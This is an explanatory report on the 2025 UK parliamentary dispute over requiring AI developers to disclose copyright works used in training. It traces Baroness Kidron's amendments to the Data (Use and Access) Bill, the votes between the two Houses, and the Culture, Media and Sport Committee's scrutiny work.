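# The Culture, Media and Sport Committee and the AI copyright dispute over the UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill

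## Copyright law, the opt-out proposal and the creative industries' campaign

Between January and June 2025, the two Houses of the UK Parliament disagreed over whether AI developers should have to disclose the copyright works they use to train their models. The House of Lords, led on this issue by the independent peer Baroness Kidron, kept adding a disclosure duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the elected House of Commons kept removing it. The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the government's culture department, supported disclosure. The Bill became law on 19 June 2025 without the duty and instead required ministers to publish reports on the subject.

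### Training and the law of copying

The relevant statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which lets the owner of a book, song, photograph or film permit or forbid copying, and counts storing a work on a computer as copying. To build an AI model, a developer downloads a collection of works, often billions of items, and may make further copies when cleaning and reformatting them for training. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), making these copies in the UK infringes copyright unless the owner has granted a licence or one of the Act's exceptions applies.

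Developers have pointed to two exceptions. Section 29A covers data mining. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the UK government consultation paper at the centre of the dispute, describes this as the automated analysis of large amounts of information. The exception applies only to non-commercial research, so it does not cover a company that trains a chatbot to sell. Section 28A permits temporary copies, such as those in a web browser's cache. Some developers argue that this exception also covers training, but the government wrote in the same paper that this was unclear.

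In 2022 the previous government announced that it would extend the mining exception to any purpose, including commercial ones. After rights holders objected, it dropped the plan and turned to a voluntary code of practice, but talks between the AI and creative industries broke down, as the law firm Pinsent Masons recounts.

Copyright is national, and the law of the country where copying takes place governs it. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States, where they rely on the defence of "fair use". A British novelist's rights under UK law, however strong, may therefore not apply to that training.

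The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned its claim over training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The High Court therefore never ruled on whether training a model in the UK on unlicensed works infringes copyright. Getty still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in November 2025. She held that a model could in principle be such a copy, but that this one was not, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not store Getty's pictures. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright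 questions* reports.

A copyright owner who sues over training has to show that a particular developer copied a particular work in the UK. The evidence is usually in the developer's records. Some developers train on public datasets that outsiders can search, but others reveal little or nothing about their sources. The finished model is seldom much help, because it does not store works the way a database does, and an owner may have to wait for it to reproduce a recognisable passage or image. Getty, unusually, could point to pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion that bore its watermarks. It still spent millions of pounds pursuing one company, and blamed the lack of transparency rules in a statement that appears in SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). Most illustrators have no such watermarks to point to and could not afford a similar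 case. But a list of training works alone would not have saved Getty's claim about training, because Getty also had to show that the copying took place in the UK.

### The four options

The government's consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. In the foreword, ministers wrote that the existing position "cannot continue", since copyright owners could not control the use of their works and developers could not tell what the law allowed. They put forward four options, numbered 0 to 3.

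Option 0 was to leave the law unchanged. Option 1 would have required an express licence for training in every case, even for firms that trained their models overseas but offered services in the UK. Ministers expected this to drive developers away and perhaps keep some of the most capable models off the British market. Option 2 would have created a broad exception, similar to Singapore's, allowing anyone to mine copyright works for any purpose with few or no restrictions. Ministers objected that owners would be unable to control or charge for the use of their work.

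The government preferred option 3, which would have let developers copy any work to which they had lawful access, including anything openly available on the web, unless the owner had reserved the rights. The government modelled this "opt-out" on Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. Under option 3, an owner's silence would have counted as consent, whereas under existing law a commercial developer has no permission unless the owner gives it.

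Under the proposed exception, developers would have to be open about what they trained on, and copyright owners would need a simple, machine-readable way to reserve their rights. Ministers wrote that they would not introduce the exception without these measures, and that the package could take effect once the technology was effective and accessible to people and firms of all sizes.

The government acknowledged that the technology needed for an opt-out was some way off. The most widely used tool was robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what automated crawlers may fetch. More than half of news publishers already used it to block the main AI crawlers, and developers generally complied. But the file applies to a whole site rather than to individual works, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a client's website depends on the client to block crawlers. It also does not let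 owners allow search engines while refusing generative AI. Owners could instead attach a marker to the work itself or enter it in a registry such as Spawning.AI's "Do Not Train", but developers did not consistently recognise the markers. None of these methods dealt easily with duplicates. A songwriter might reserve the rights in the copy on her own site while unmarked copies circulated elsewhere, and the government asked consultation respondents what developers should do about those copies.

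The UK government accepted that copyright owners' arguments for transparency had merit, that openness would be "crucial" to enforcing copyright, and that regulation might be necessary. It suggested duties to disclose specific works and datasets, identify web crawlers and keep records. But ministers saw disclosure as part of a bargain that also included the new copyright exception, and they wanted to settle both together after the consultation. Baroness Kidron and her allies wanted disclosure straight away, to support existing copyright law.

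### A data bill and a committee without a vote

They used a Bill that the government had introduced in the Lords in October 2024, about eight weeks before the consultation opened. It covered schemes for sharing customer data between businesses, digital proof of identity, a map of underground pipes and cables, electronic registers of births and deaths, changes to data protection law and a new structure for the data protection regulator. As introduced, it contained nothing about AI and copyright, but it was a bill about data and was passing through the Lords just as the argument over training data intensified.

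The Culture, Media and Sport Committee had no formal part in amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill. A Commons select committee cannot change the text of a bill, though its members may propose amendments and vote on them as individual MPs. The committee could therefore influence the Bill only by persuasion. Select committees choose their own inquiries, take written and oral evidence and publish reports, to which the government normally replies within two months. They also question ministers in person and by letter. The committee held a joint hearing on AI and copyright in February 2025. Its *AI and copyright* (2026) is a letter of 13 October 2026 in which the chair, the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage, put six questions to the minister for creative industries, starting with who in government was now responsible for the subject.

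### "Make It Fair" and the silent album

The creative industries timed their largest protest for 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, when national and regional newspapers carried the same "Make It Fair" design across their front pages. The launch statement in ALPSP's *Make it Fair* appealed to the public to help secure "proper financial reward from AI firms". *Make It Fair*, published by the News Media Association, the trade body for news publishers, reports that more than a third of those who saw the campaign on its first day took some action. This is the organisers' own figure, and it counts sharing a post as well as writing to an MP.

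On the same day, more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. The album's website lists Kate Bush, Annie Lennox, Damon Albarn and Hans Zimmer among the co-writers. Ed Newton-Rex, the composer and former AI executive who organised the album, said the proposals would hand musicians' life's work to AI companies for free. Engadget's *UK creatives protest AI copyright law changes with silent album and campaign* reports that the track titles, read in order, form the sentence "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies."

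Paul McCartney told the BBC in January that a change in the law could allow AI to rip off artists and leave young songwriters without ownership of what they wrote. He later joined more than 400 artists and organisations, including Elton John, Dua Lipa and Coldplay, in an open letter urging the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to accept Baroness Kidron's disclosure amendment. The letter appeared on 10 May, two days before the Lords voted again. In a BBC interview on 18 May, Elton John called ministers "absolute losers", said he felt betrayed and described the plan to let AI firms use artists' work without payment as theft.

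The campaigners wanted the government to abandon the opt-out, make developers disclose what they had used, and ensure that creators were paid. Creators needed disclosure to turn their existing rights into payment. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's 2026 petition to Parliament, renewed the demand for disclosure, asking for enough detail to let creators identify the use of their work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences.

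No version of the Bill made it legal to train AI on copyright works, though people following the dispute could easily have thought otherwise. The exception musicians feared appeared only in the consultation paper. Enacting it would have required legislation that the government never introduced, and in March 2026 the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. The Lords' amendments, which the Commons removed, would have placed a new duty on developers. Copyright owners kept their existing rights, which remained difficult to enforce.

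### The developers' case

Developers rely on the same territorial rule that frustrates owners. They can train in the United States, Japan or Singapore, so they argue that a strict British rule would only move training abroad, and that British owners might then earn nothing from it while Britain lost the investment. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* records developers' complaint that they struggle to get enough data to train large models in the UK.

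This argument clearly has some merit, since the large firms do train elsewhere, but it is much less certain how far a change in copyright law would bring them back. The UK government acknowledged in its 2026 report that it did not know whether reform would attract significant investment, and it listed computing facilities and energy costs among the other factors that decide where a firm trains. The law in permissive countries is also unsettled. Dozens of American lawsuits concern fair use. Australia ruled out a mining exception in October 2025, and a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked plan there for an opt-out.

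The argument is stronger for small companies. The Startup Coalition, which represents them, told the government that many British start-ups take an existing model and train it further for a particular task. A firm adapting a model to legal research or medical diagnosis usually does that work in the UK, on specialist data, and cannot easily move it to California. UK copyright law therefore restricts such a firm more than it restricts the American company that built the original model. The non-commercial limit in section 29A also excludes businesses whose products do not compete with any artist, such as a company mining journal articles for possible drugs.

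Developers also had reason to worry about opt-out technology. In the EU, it had not always been clear what counted as a valid reservation, and under option 3 a developer that overlooked one would have infringed copyright. Some respondents from the AI and research sectors thought the option too restrictive to make Britain competitive, but it had supporters outside the industry. Keller (2025), responding for the Open Future Foundation, called the EU's version a sensible balance.

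A separate objection was that disclosing training data would be expensive. A training set may contain billions of items, many with no clear owner, which a small firm would struggle to catalogue. Some of the information is also confidential under commercial contracts or would reveal trade secrets. The EU's AI Act addresses these concerns by requiring a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, which a developer can provide largely by naming its main data collections. This limits the burden, but a novelist may learn very little from the summary about whether a developer copied a particular book.

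## What the Kidron amendments required and how the two Houses dealt with them

Baroness Kidron put four versions of her proposal to the Lords, each with less immediate legal force than the one before. The first would have made AI developers obey UK copyright law and show copyright owners what they had trained on, with a regulator to punish those that refused. The last would only have made ministers publish a statement and a draft Bill. The difference would matter, for example, to a British novelist who suspects that an American company, whose chatbot has many users in the UK, trained it on her book in California.

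### The January package

Peers voted the first version of Kidron's amendments into the Bill on 28 January 2025. Kidron later explained it to MPs clause by clause in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. It covered operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK, such as marketing a model there. They would have had to comply with UK copyright law throughout a model's life, identify their crawlers, and use separate crawlers for separate purposes, so that a website could allow a search engine's crawler without also providing data to an AI model. They would also have had to disclose the works they had scraped in enough detail for a creator to find an individual title. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, could have fined them, and copyright owners could have sued them for failing to comply.

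The novelist could have found out whether the company had used her book, and then complained to the Commissioner or gone to court. Enforcement depended on further regulations, for which Kidron's account gives no date. The package would also have helped if the model was trained in California, because it applied UK copyright law to models trained abroad. Kidron thought existing law might already cover these models, and cited Getty's "infringing copy" argument against Stability AI, which the High Court later rejected. Her later amendments did not try to extend copyright law in this way, so under them the novelist might have learned that the company had used her book but still had no claim in a British court over the training.

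A trade body for the largest technology firms objected that disclosure could reveal trade secrets and make models less secure. Kidron replied that copyright owners would learn only whether a developer had used their own work. That is a good answer for a novelist, but a large publisher asking about its whole catalogue might learn a lot about how a developer chose its data.

### From regulations to a draft Bill

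The Commons removed the January clauses, and on 7 May MPs voted down New Clause 2, which would have restored copyright provisions. Kidron put forward Amendment 49B on 12 May. The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a paper listing motions for debate, contains the text of this amendment and the two later versions.

Amendment 49B dealt with information and would not have changed copyright law. It would have required ministers to make regulations for any business whose service included an AI model, if the service had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market. Kidron's January amendments had included a similar test, which she based on the Online Safety Act. Ministers later objected that Britain could not exercise powers abroad that it did not have, but the test applied to companies that wanted to serve British customers, wherever they had trained their models.

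These businesses would have had to publish information about the text and data they used at every stage, from initial training to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. They would also have had to give copyright owners a way to identify all their works that had gone into the model, and to name their bots, each bot's purpose and the legal entity responsible for it. 49B adopted the enforcement rules the Bill already contained for its data-sharing schemes, including financial penalties, but did not name the Information Commissioner. It allowed lighter requirements for small companies.

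Ministers would have had 12 months from the passing of the Act to put draft regulations before Parliament, and both Houses would then have had to approve them. The novelist might therefore have had to wait until the second half of 2026 or later before she could search for her book.

Amendment 49D, of 19 May, was shorter. It would have required developers to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" that let them identify the use of their works and how the developer had obtained them. Kidron dropped the requirement for a search mechanism and the separate duty to name bots. Draft regulations would have been due within six months of the government publishing its own report on copyright and AI, which ministers then had 12 months to produce, so the draft might not have appeared until December 2026. The novelist could still have learned that the company had used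 her book, and perhaps that it had taken the text from a pirate site. But the regulations could provide for enforcement and no longer had to, so the minister would have decided what penalty, if any, a company faced for refusing to tell her.

Amendment 49F, on 2 June, placed duties on the government and none on developers. Within three months of the report, the Secretary of State would have had to tell the Commons how much infringement he thought was taking place, at home and overseas, what harm it did and whether existing powers were adequate. The government would have had to publish a draft Bill on disclosure on the same day as that statement. The draft had to go further than 49D in some respects, by providing for enforcement and making developers name the third parties that had supplied their data. Committees in both Houses would have examined it, but 49F did not oblige ministers to introduce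 a real Bill afterwards. By September 2026 at the latest, the novelist would have had the minister's view of the scale of the problem, but she would have learned nothing about her own book.

### The votes

The Lords figures below come from the division lists in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Most of the Commons figures come from the vote-tracking site Beyond the Vote, starting with its *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). The figure for 10 June is from TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), which counts named MPs. TheyWorkForYou has three fewer votes on the government side for 14 May than Beyond the Vote, so the official figure for 10 June may also be slightly higher than the one given here. Vaz (2025), a Labour MP's summary of the Bill's last stages, records the Lords' agreement on 11 June without a count.

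| Date (2025) | House | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Amendment 44A, part of the January package | 145–126 in favour | UK Parliament |
| 7 May | Commons | New Clause 2, to restore copyright provisions | 287–88 against | Beyond the Vote |
| 12 May | Lords | 49B | 272–125 in favour | UK Parliament |
| 14 May | Commons | Reject 49B | 297–168 in favour | Beyond the Vote |
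| 19 May | Lords | 49D | 289–118 in favour | UK Parliament |
| 22 May | Commons | Reject 49D | 195–124 in favour | Beyond the Vote |
| 2 June | Lords | 49F | 242–116 in favour | UK Parliament |
| 3 June | Commons | Reject 49F | 317–185 in favour | Beyond the Vote |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | 221–116 in favour | UK Parliament |
| 10 June | Commons | Insist on rejecting 49F and offer reporting duties instead | 303–189 in favour | TheyWorkForYou |
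| 11 June | Lords | Give up 49F and accept the reporting duties | Agreed | Vaz |

The January vote was on a supporting provision that would have required the Information Commissioner's reports to cover the new enforcement work. The vote was close because few Conservatives took part. That day, 22 Conservative peers voted with Kidron, compared with 156 on 12 May. Liberal Democrat peers supported her in similar numbers throughout.

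### Financial privilege

The Commons' only formal reason for rejecting 49B and 49D was that each "would involve charges on public funds", and it gave no opinion on disclosure. This ground is called financial privilege and rests on the Commons' control of tax and spending. By convention the Lords does not insist on an amendment rejected on this ground, though it may propose a different one, so Kidron had to write a new amendment each time.

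The financial privilege objection had some substance for 49B, since somebody would have had to pay for enforcement, but it was weaker for 49D. In the debate of 22 May, which Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reproduces, a Conservative MP complained that an amendment with no spending requirement could hardly involve financial privilege. The Deputy Speaker answered that this was a decision for the Chair, not the government. 49D did leave enforcement optional, which supported the MP's complaint, but ministers would still have had to prepare regulations. Kidron later called the threshold for invoking privilege "a very low bar".

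Amendment 49F gave the Commons much less to object to on grounds of cost. It set up no enforcement scheme and required no regulations, only a statement and a draft Bill, which officials could write as part of their normal work. On 10 June the Deputy Speaker confirmed that nothing in the Lords' message engaged financial privilege. The Commons therefore had to answer 49F on the merits, which may have been Kidron's aim. According to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason*, the Commons rejected it because the reports ministers had already agreed to publish made the statement unnecessary, and because it was wrong to demand draft legislation within three months of those reports. But to get this answer, Kidron had given up any direct duty on developers, and she told peers that there were better amendments than 49F.

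### Kyle's concession and the case for waiting

Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, led for the government on 22 May and softened his position on the opt-out. He regretted that the consultation had coincided with the Bill, and that by naming a preferred option he had appeared to take sides. When an MP asked him to confirm that he had abandoned the opt-out, Kyle replied that he had believed it "could have offered an opportunity to bring both sides together", but now accepted that this was not the case. He did not formally withdraw the option, and the government did not drop it as its preference until March 2026. Kyle also called transparency essential, promised working groups from both industries, and asked MPs to reject amendment 49D.

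Ministers mainly argued that Parliament should deal with AI and copyright in a single law. Chris Bryant, who led for the government in the other Commons debates on the amendments, asked on 3 June what would happen if Parliament required disclosure without enforcement and companies refused. He added that the music industry and publishers needed different information, and that nobody had settled who should own the copyright in AI-generated material. The government also had about 11,500 consultation responses to work through.

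Sir Julian Smith, a Conservative MP, replied that ministers had no such Bill in their legislative programme and would not give a date for one, while developers kept taking creators' work. On 10 June Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, cited figures showing that 58% of the Association of Photographers' members had lost commissions to generative AI, with an average loss, according to Westminster Brief, of £14,400 per photographer. These figures come from a trade association and measure competition from AI. Disclosure might have helped photographers demand licence fees, but it would not have restored the lost commissions.

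Bryant was right that Kidron's amendments would have delivered nothing immediately, since even 49B allowed a year for draft regulations. But a comprehensive law would take at least as long, and ministers would not commit to a timetable for it. His point about enforcement was weaker, because 49B had provided for enforcement and the Commons had rejected it on grounds of cost. Lord Freyberg, an independent peer, pointed out that some companies would obey a disclosure rule without being forced to, and that secrecy gave an advantage to companies that infringed copyright.

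Ministers disagreed about how clear the existing law was. Kyle called it "very certain" but unfit for the digital age. Bryant also said it was clear, but the next day the Lords minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, told peers it was "complex and disputed". If Kyle and Bryant were right, the main thing copyright owners lacked was the information to enforce their rights, which Kidron's amendments were meant to provide.

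### A power held in reserve

Kyle complained that 49D did "not include powers of enforcement". This was wrong, since subsection (5) allowed the regulations to provide for enforcement. He argued more convincingly that the amendment left too much to the Secretary of State, and that his successors might use the powers in very different ways.

Several Labour MPs proposed a compromise in which ministers would take a backstop power, to use if voluntary arrangements failed. Polly Billington argued that Kyle had more reason to take the power now because he could not promise when a new Bill would come. On 3 June, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, she cited the Digital Economy Act 2010 as a precedent. She said it had included a "Napster clause", named after the file-sharing service, to reassure the music industry that the government could act if illegal downloading got out of hand. Bryant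 replied that Parliament cannot amend regulations, only accept or reject them. A week later he said that the 2010 Act had followed a White Paper and full legislation, and that the next government never put most of it into effect.

A backstop power would not have compelled ministers to do anything, so they would have given up little by accepting it, and it would have guaranteed the novelist nothing. It might still have been useful in the working groups, because developers would have known that ministers could impose disclosure if talks failed. Kyle's objection to ministerial discretion applied more strongly to a backstop than to 49D, which at least stated what copyright owners had to be able to find out. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the government had dismissed an amendment of this kind with little consideration.

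### Could Parliament demand a Bill?

Bryant argued against 49F on the grounds that no Parliament can bind its successor and that one session cannot bind the next. He could not think of any earlier Bill that had required a future Bill and specified its contents. He also asked who would decide that the draft Bill had broken the law if its enforcement provisions were too weak.

The opposition replied that 49F only set a timetable. Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, said it left ministers free to choose how disclosure should work. That was mostly true, although the draft had to contain certain things. The constitutional objection seems overstated, because 49F required ministers to publish a draft but did not require Parliament to pass it, and a later Parliament could have repealed the requirement. But nobody gave a good answer when Bryant asked who would decide whether a draft was adequate.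 Bryant also made the practical objection that examining a draft Bill first would delay the real one. This was a reasonable concern for a government that intended to legislate soon, but ministers would not say when they would legislate.

### The last week

On 4 June the government offered peers faster, broader reports and a progress statement. Kidron instead asked the Lords to insist on Amendment 49F.

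A Bill cannot normally become law until both Houses agree on its text. If the Lords insists on an amendment and the Commons insists on rejecting it without offering an alternative, a situation known as double insistence, the Bill falls. The Commons can eventually override the Lords under the Parliament Acts, but only on Bills that begin in the Commons, and this Bill began in the Lords.

Baroness Jones warned that peers were putting the whole Bill at risk, including new offences covering intimate deepfakes and rules to preserve a child's online data for a coroner after the child's death. Kidron replied that the Lords had not yet insisted on any of its amendments, so its vote could not make the Bill fall. The Commons could accept 49F, offer something in its place, or let the Bill fall. She had checked this with the Public Bill Office, which advises on procedure. She was right about that day's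 vote, but the Bill was now close to falling. It would fall if the Commons rejected 49F without offering an alternative, or if it offered one and the Lords refused to give way.

Kidron therefore promised to accept whatever the Commons decided next and not to press the matter again. She said she believed in the pre-eminence of the elected House. She also had a personal stake in the Bill, since she and other peers had first proposed its provisions on coroners and bereaved parents as amendments. Her promise made it safer for peers to vote with her, and Lord Berkeley of Knighton used it to assure them that nobody was trying to defeat the Bill. But ministers also learned from it that they could reject 49F without further opposition from her, and Bryant quoted the promise in the Commons on 10 June.

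Ministers argued that the unelected House should give way because MPs had voted on the issue repeatedly. Bryant added that both main parties had promised a data Bill before the 2024 election, and that by tradition the Lords does not obstruct such commitments. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, denied that the Bill was a manifesto commitment. Bryant himself said that neither party had mentioned copyright in connection with it, so voters had not endorsed a Bill without disclosure requirements either. Lord Russell of Liverpool, an independent, said that 14 Bills starting in the Lords since 1997 had gone through at least three rounds of ping-pong, two of them through five. Bryant replied that this dispute, unlike earlier long ones, was about something the government had left out of a Bill rather than something it had put in.

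Lord Rooker, a former Labour MP, thought that insisting would help the Commons, which had so far only been able to vote yes or no. Other Labour peers disagreed with insisting. Lord Knight voted with the government on the issue for the first time because he feared losing the Bill and saw some movement from ministers. Lord Brennan, who had supported Kidron in the earlier rounds of ping-pong, would not defy the elected House again over an amendment he considered inadequate. Kidron won the 4 June vote by 105, although only five Labour peers voted with her, down from eighteen on 19 May.

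Some peers suspected that the government was resisting the amendments because of pressure from Washington. Lord Pannick, an independent, asked how much weight ministers had given to American concerns. Baroness Jones said that the trade deal with the United States contained no side deals, but this did not fully answer his question.

On 10 June the Commons insisted on rejecting 49F but offered reporting duties in its place, so the Bill was not lost. A House of Lords paper of the same date sets out the government's motion for peers to accept this exchange. Peers agreed on 11 June, and the Bill became law on 19 June without giving a novelist the right to ask an AI company whether it had used her book.

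## What the committee did and how much it changed

Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked ministers in October 2024 to make AI companies disclose their training data. The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill later that month. Over the following eight months, the committee questioned witnesses, wrote to ministers and made a recommendation on AI training in a report, while Dinenage spoke in the Commons debates on the Kidron amendments. Committee members normally agree reports together, so a recommendation in one has support from several parties, including Labour. In the debates Dinenage spoke only for herself, often in stronger terms than any the committee had agreed.

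### Earlier reports and the October letter

The committee had already opposed a government of Dinenage's own party, the Conservatives, on this subject, so her later criticism of Labour was not just opposition politics. After ministers proposed in 2022 to let companies mine copyright works for commercial purposes, the committee urged them to abandon the plan and "regain the trust" of the creative industries, according to Arts Professional's *Scrap AI copyright exemption to protect creatives, say MPs*.

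The committee also examined the talks between AI firms and rights holders that the previous government had set up. Dinenage later told MPs that the AI companies had left the talks because developers acting in bad faith benefited from the existing situation and thought they had nothing to lose. In April 2024 the committee called for enforceable ways of paying creators and, if necessary, new copyright rules (Woutersen, 2024, *‘Ensure creators are paid or legislate on AI’ MPs tell UK government*). It also recommended a small levy on sales of electronic devices to compensate creators for private copying. The new Labour government did not commit to the levy in its response (WiredGov, 2024, *Creator remuneration*).

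By then Dinenage feared that Labour would revive the mining exception. *Caroline Dinenage MP writes to Lisa Nandy* (2024) argued to the culture secretary that an exception would remove any reason for technology companies to negotiate with the creative industries. Dinenage wrote that the only thing the government "actually needs to do" was make companies say which creative works they used, so that both sides could discuss terms. She did not ask for a regulator to enforce this or for British rules to cover models trained abroad, both of which Kidron proposed in January.

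### The hearing of 4 February

The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee opened its work on "AI and copyright" on 24 January 2025. Eleven days later it held a joint hearing with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2025) contains the transcript. Google and OpenAI declined invitations to appear because the government's consultation was still open, and the committees chose not to press them. MPs therefore could not question the companies whose training practices were most in dispute. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition spoke for smaller developers and would not answer on OpenAI's behalf.

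Ali wanted option 2, the broad exception with few restrictions, because British start-ups compete with firms in the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. Dinenage pointed out that American courts had not settled whether fair use covered training. Ali also attacked the package that peers had voted into the Bill a week earlier, arguing that its reach beyond the UK would stop companies from even offering their models in Britain.

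James Smith, who runs Human Native AI, a British marketplace where AI companies buy data, wanted the industry to leave its "Napster era" and license what it used. He said this was slow because a television producer may have to clear rights with writers, performers and the owners of background music before offering a programme for training, and until about 18 months earlier contracts had not mentioned such training. Each licence also needed its own negotiation and technical link for delivering the data. Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association thought collective licensing, in which one body sells licences for many owners, could help small publishers. Publishers had received more than £43 million through collective licences over the previous year. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times, which had licensed its journalism to OpenAI, doubted that licensing was so difficult. He offered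 to send MPs a list of the licensing officers for the whole British press, and said AI companies simply did not want to pay.

Sebastian Posth, whose company Liccium manages rights information, gave the most detailed evidence on opt-out tools. He had helped develop the International Standard Content Code, a short identifier that software calculates from a media file. A photographer would generate the code for a picture, attach her terms to it, sign them digitally and put them in a public register, where she could later change them. A developer with a copy of the picture would run the same software, get the same or a similar code and look up her terms. The method would work even if somebody had removed the photographer's name from the file or posted the picture on another site, where her own site's robots.txt file would not apply.

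Posth admitted that the technology was at an early stage. Smith supported it but doubted that every creative business had the skills to use it, or that owners of archives going back centuries would do the work without a commercial reason. Ali worried about how much it would cost start-ups to keep checking for new opt-outs.

Developers using Posth's method would also generate codes for everything they trained on, which would give them much of the information they needed for disclosure. Onwurah asked the first three witnesses whether it was technically possible to identify every piece of creative content that went into a model. Ali said no, and Smith and Posth said yes. Smith and Posth sold services that a disclosure rule would make more valuable, and Ali represented companies that would have to comply, so their answers did not settle much. Smith's evidence was more useful on the narrower point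 that a developer who bought all its data through his marketplace could get a compliance report from it, though this would not help a company that had already scraped the web.

Rogerson explained why blocking crawlers gave publishers little control. A company working with the Financial Times had found about 1,000 bots scraping some 3,000 publishers, with an average of 15 taking data from each publisher for AI models. Some bot operators resold the material to AI companies, and publishers could not tell who the buyers were. He added that Google and Microsoft sold AI developers access to their search indexes. A newspaper that wants readers to find its pages has to let search engines read them, so its articles can end up in an AI product without its knowledge.

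The composer Max Richter said he had "literally no way" to find out whether somebody had trained a model on his work, although music generators could produce pieces that sounded uncannily like his. An MP quoted Ed Newton-Rex, the organiser of the silent album, who had asked what use it was for creators to know their work had been copied if they could do nothing about it. Merali replied that creators needed licensing and applicable copyright law as well as transparency. Rogerson wanted to keep copyright law as it was and add transparency, an option the government had left out of its consultation.

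### The February letter and the ministers' reply

On 25 February, the day the consultation closed, the two committees sent ministers a joint response. They asked for practical measures to show what data developers trained on, and for robust ways to enforce copyright and compensate owners. They also told ministers to publish a full impact assessment of each option in the consultation, and not to go ahead with the preferred option until there was a working technical solution that everyone could use. Mann (2025) reported these requests in *MPs respond to AI, copyright consultation*, alongside comments from the two chairs.

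The chairs' comments differed in emphasis. Dinenage compared the opt-out to letting burglars into any house without a large sign on the door forbidding theft. Her objection was to the principle of an opt-out, so better technology would not resolve it. Onwurah was confident that technology could provide a solution and called the status quo "unsustainable". The joint letter left room for both views because it made the exception conditional on working tools without ruling it out permanently.

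Kyle and Nandy (2025), the science and culture secretaries, replied on 21 March that ministers would not legislate for a mining exception until owners had workable technology for reserving their rights. This met one of the committees' requests, but it was hardly a concession, because the consultation paper had attached a similar condition. Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, had also told Dinenage's committee the same in January, as one of its members recalled at the joint hearing. On the impact assessment, Kyle and Nandy pointed to an options assessment the government had already published, said that public evidence was limited and did not promise a fuller study. They said officials were planning technical working groups on transparency, and gave no timetable for the government's decision.

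In an April report on British film and high-end television, the committee recommended that the government require a licence whenever developers use creative works to train AI, according to SCL's *Select Committee report on British film and high-end television* (2025). This recommendation is close to option 1, which ministers had warned would drive developers away, and goes further than the disclosure duty that Dinenage had called sufficient six months earlier.

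### Dinenage in the Commons

In her longest speech on the Bill, on 7 May, Dinenage drew on the joint hearing and backed new clauses on copyright compliance, crawlers, training data and enforcement. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reproduces the debate, in which she said the committees had heard that thousands of crawlers were targeting publishers and that many, "if not most", ignored signals such as robots.txt. This overstated the evidence, since Rogerson had spoken of about 1,000 bots and some violations, and nobody at the hearing had estimated what share of crawlers broke the rules. She argued, with better support, that most creators could not afford to sue a large technology company, so she wanted the Information Commissioner to investigate and punish offenders. She also noted that California had introduced transparency requirements without developers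 leaving Silicon Valley.

Bryant gave evidence to the committee again on 13 May. The next day in the Chamber, Dinenage quoted his statement that the best AI was built on "premium content", which developers could not get without paying. She argued that if he believed this, he should make developers disclose what they were taking, because some were pretending to negotiate licences with owners while scraping their work. Bryant stood by his evidence and agreed that better data produced better AI, but he still asked MPs to reject the amendment. The two positions were compatible, because a minister can want developers to pay for good material without accepting that Parliament must force them to disclose what they use.

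Later in the same debate, Dinenage blamed the government for the creative industries' alarm. She said that the science department had promoted the opt-out as a way to expand the AI industry, and that ministers had then named it as their preferred option. Bryant answered that he had used the term "rights reservation" rather than "opt-out" because the package was supposed to give owners more control. He conceded that ministers might have done better to bring the two industries together at their first consultation meetings instead of holding them in separate rooms.

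On 22 May Dinenage told Kyle that the law was not uncertain and that commercial AI training on British copyright works was illegal in the UK. On the government's reading of the law, she was right about unlicensed copying in Britain, but her statement did not cover models trained in California. Kyle replied that he had never called the law uncertain. When she asked how and when the government would enforce the law if not through this Bill, he promised legislation "in the most rapid fashion possible" but gave no date. Six days later she wrote to him about the government's justification for its proposals (Dinenage, 2025, *Letter from Dame Caroline Dinenage MP, Committee Chair*).

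By 3 June the Lords was asking only for a ministerial statement and a draft Bill. Dinenage accused AI companies of the "biggest copyright heist in history" and asked who was "really pulling the strings" in government. Bryant denied that anyone was pulling his. Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Caroline Dinenage contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) also records that she asked him that day about the new industry working groups. She said the last government's group had failed because AI companies did not engage, and asked whether he had any sign that they would behave differently. "We will make sure that they engage," he replied. He thought the campaign she and others had led would help persuade the companies to take part, but he named no penalty for any that refused.

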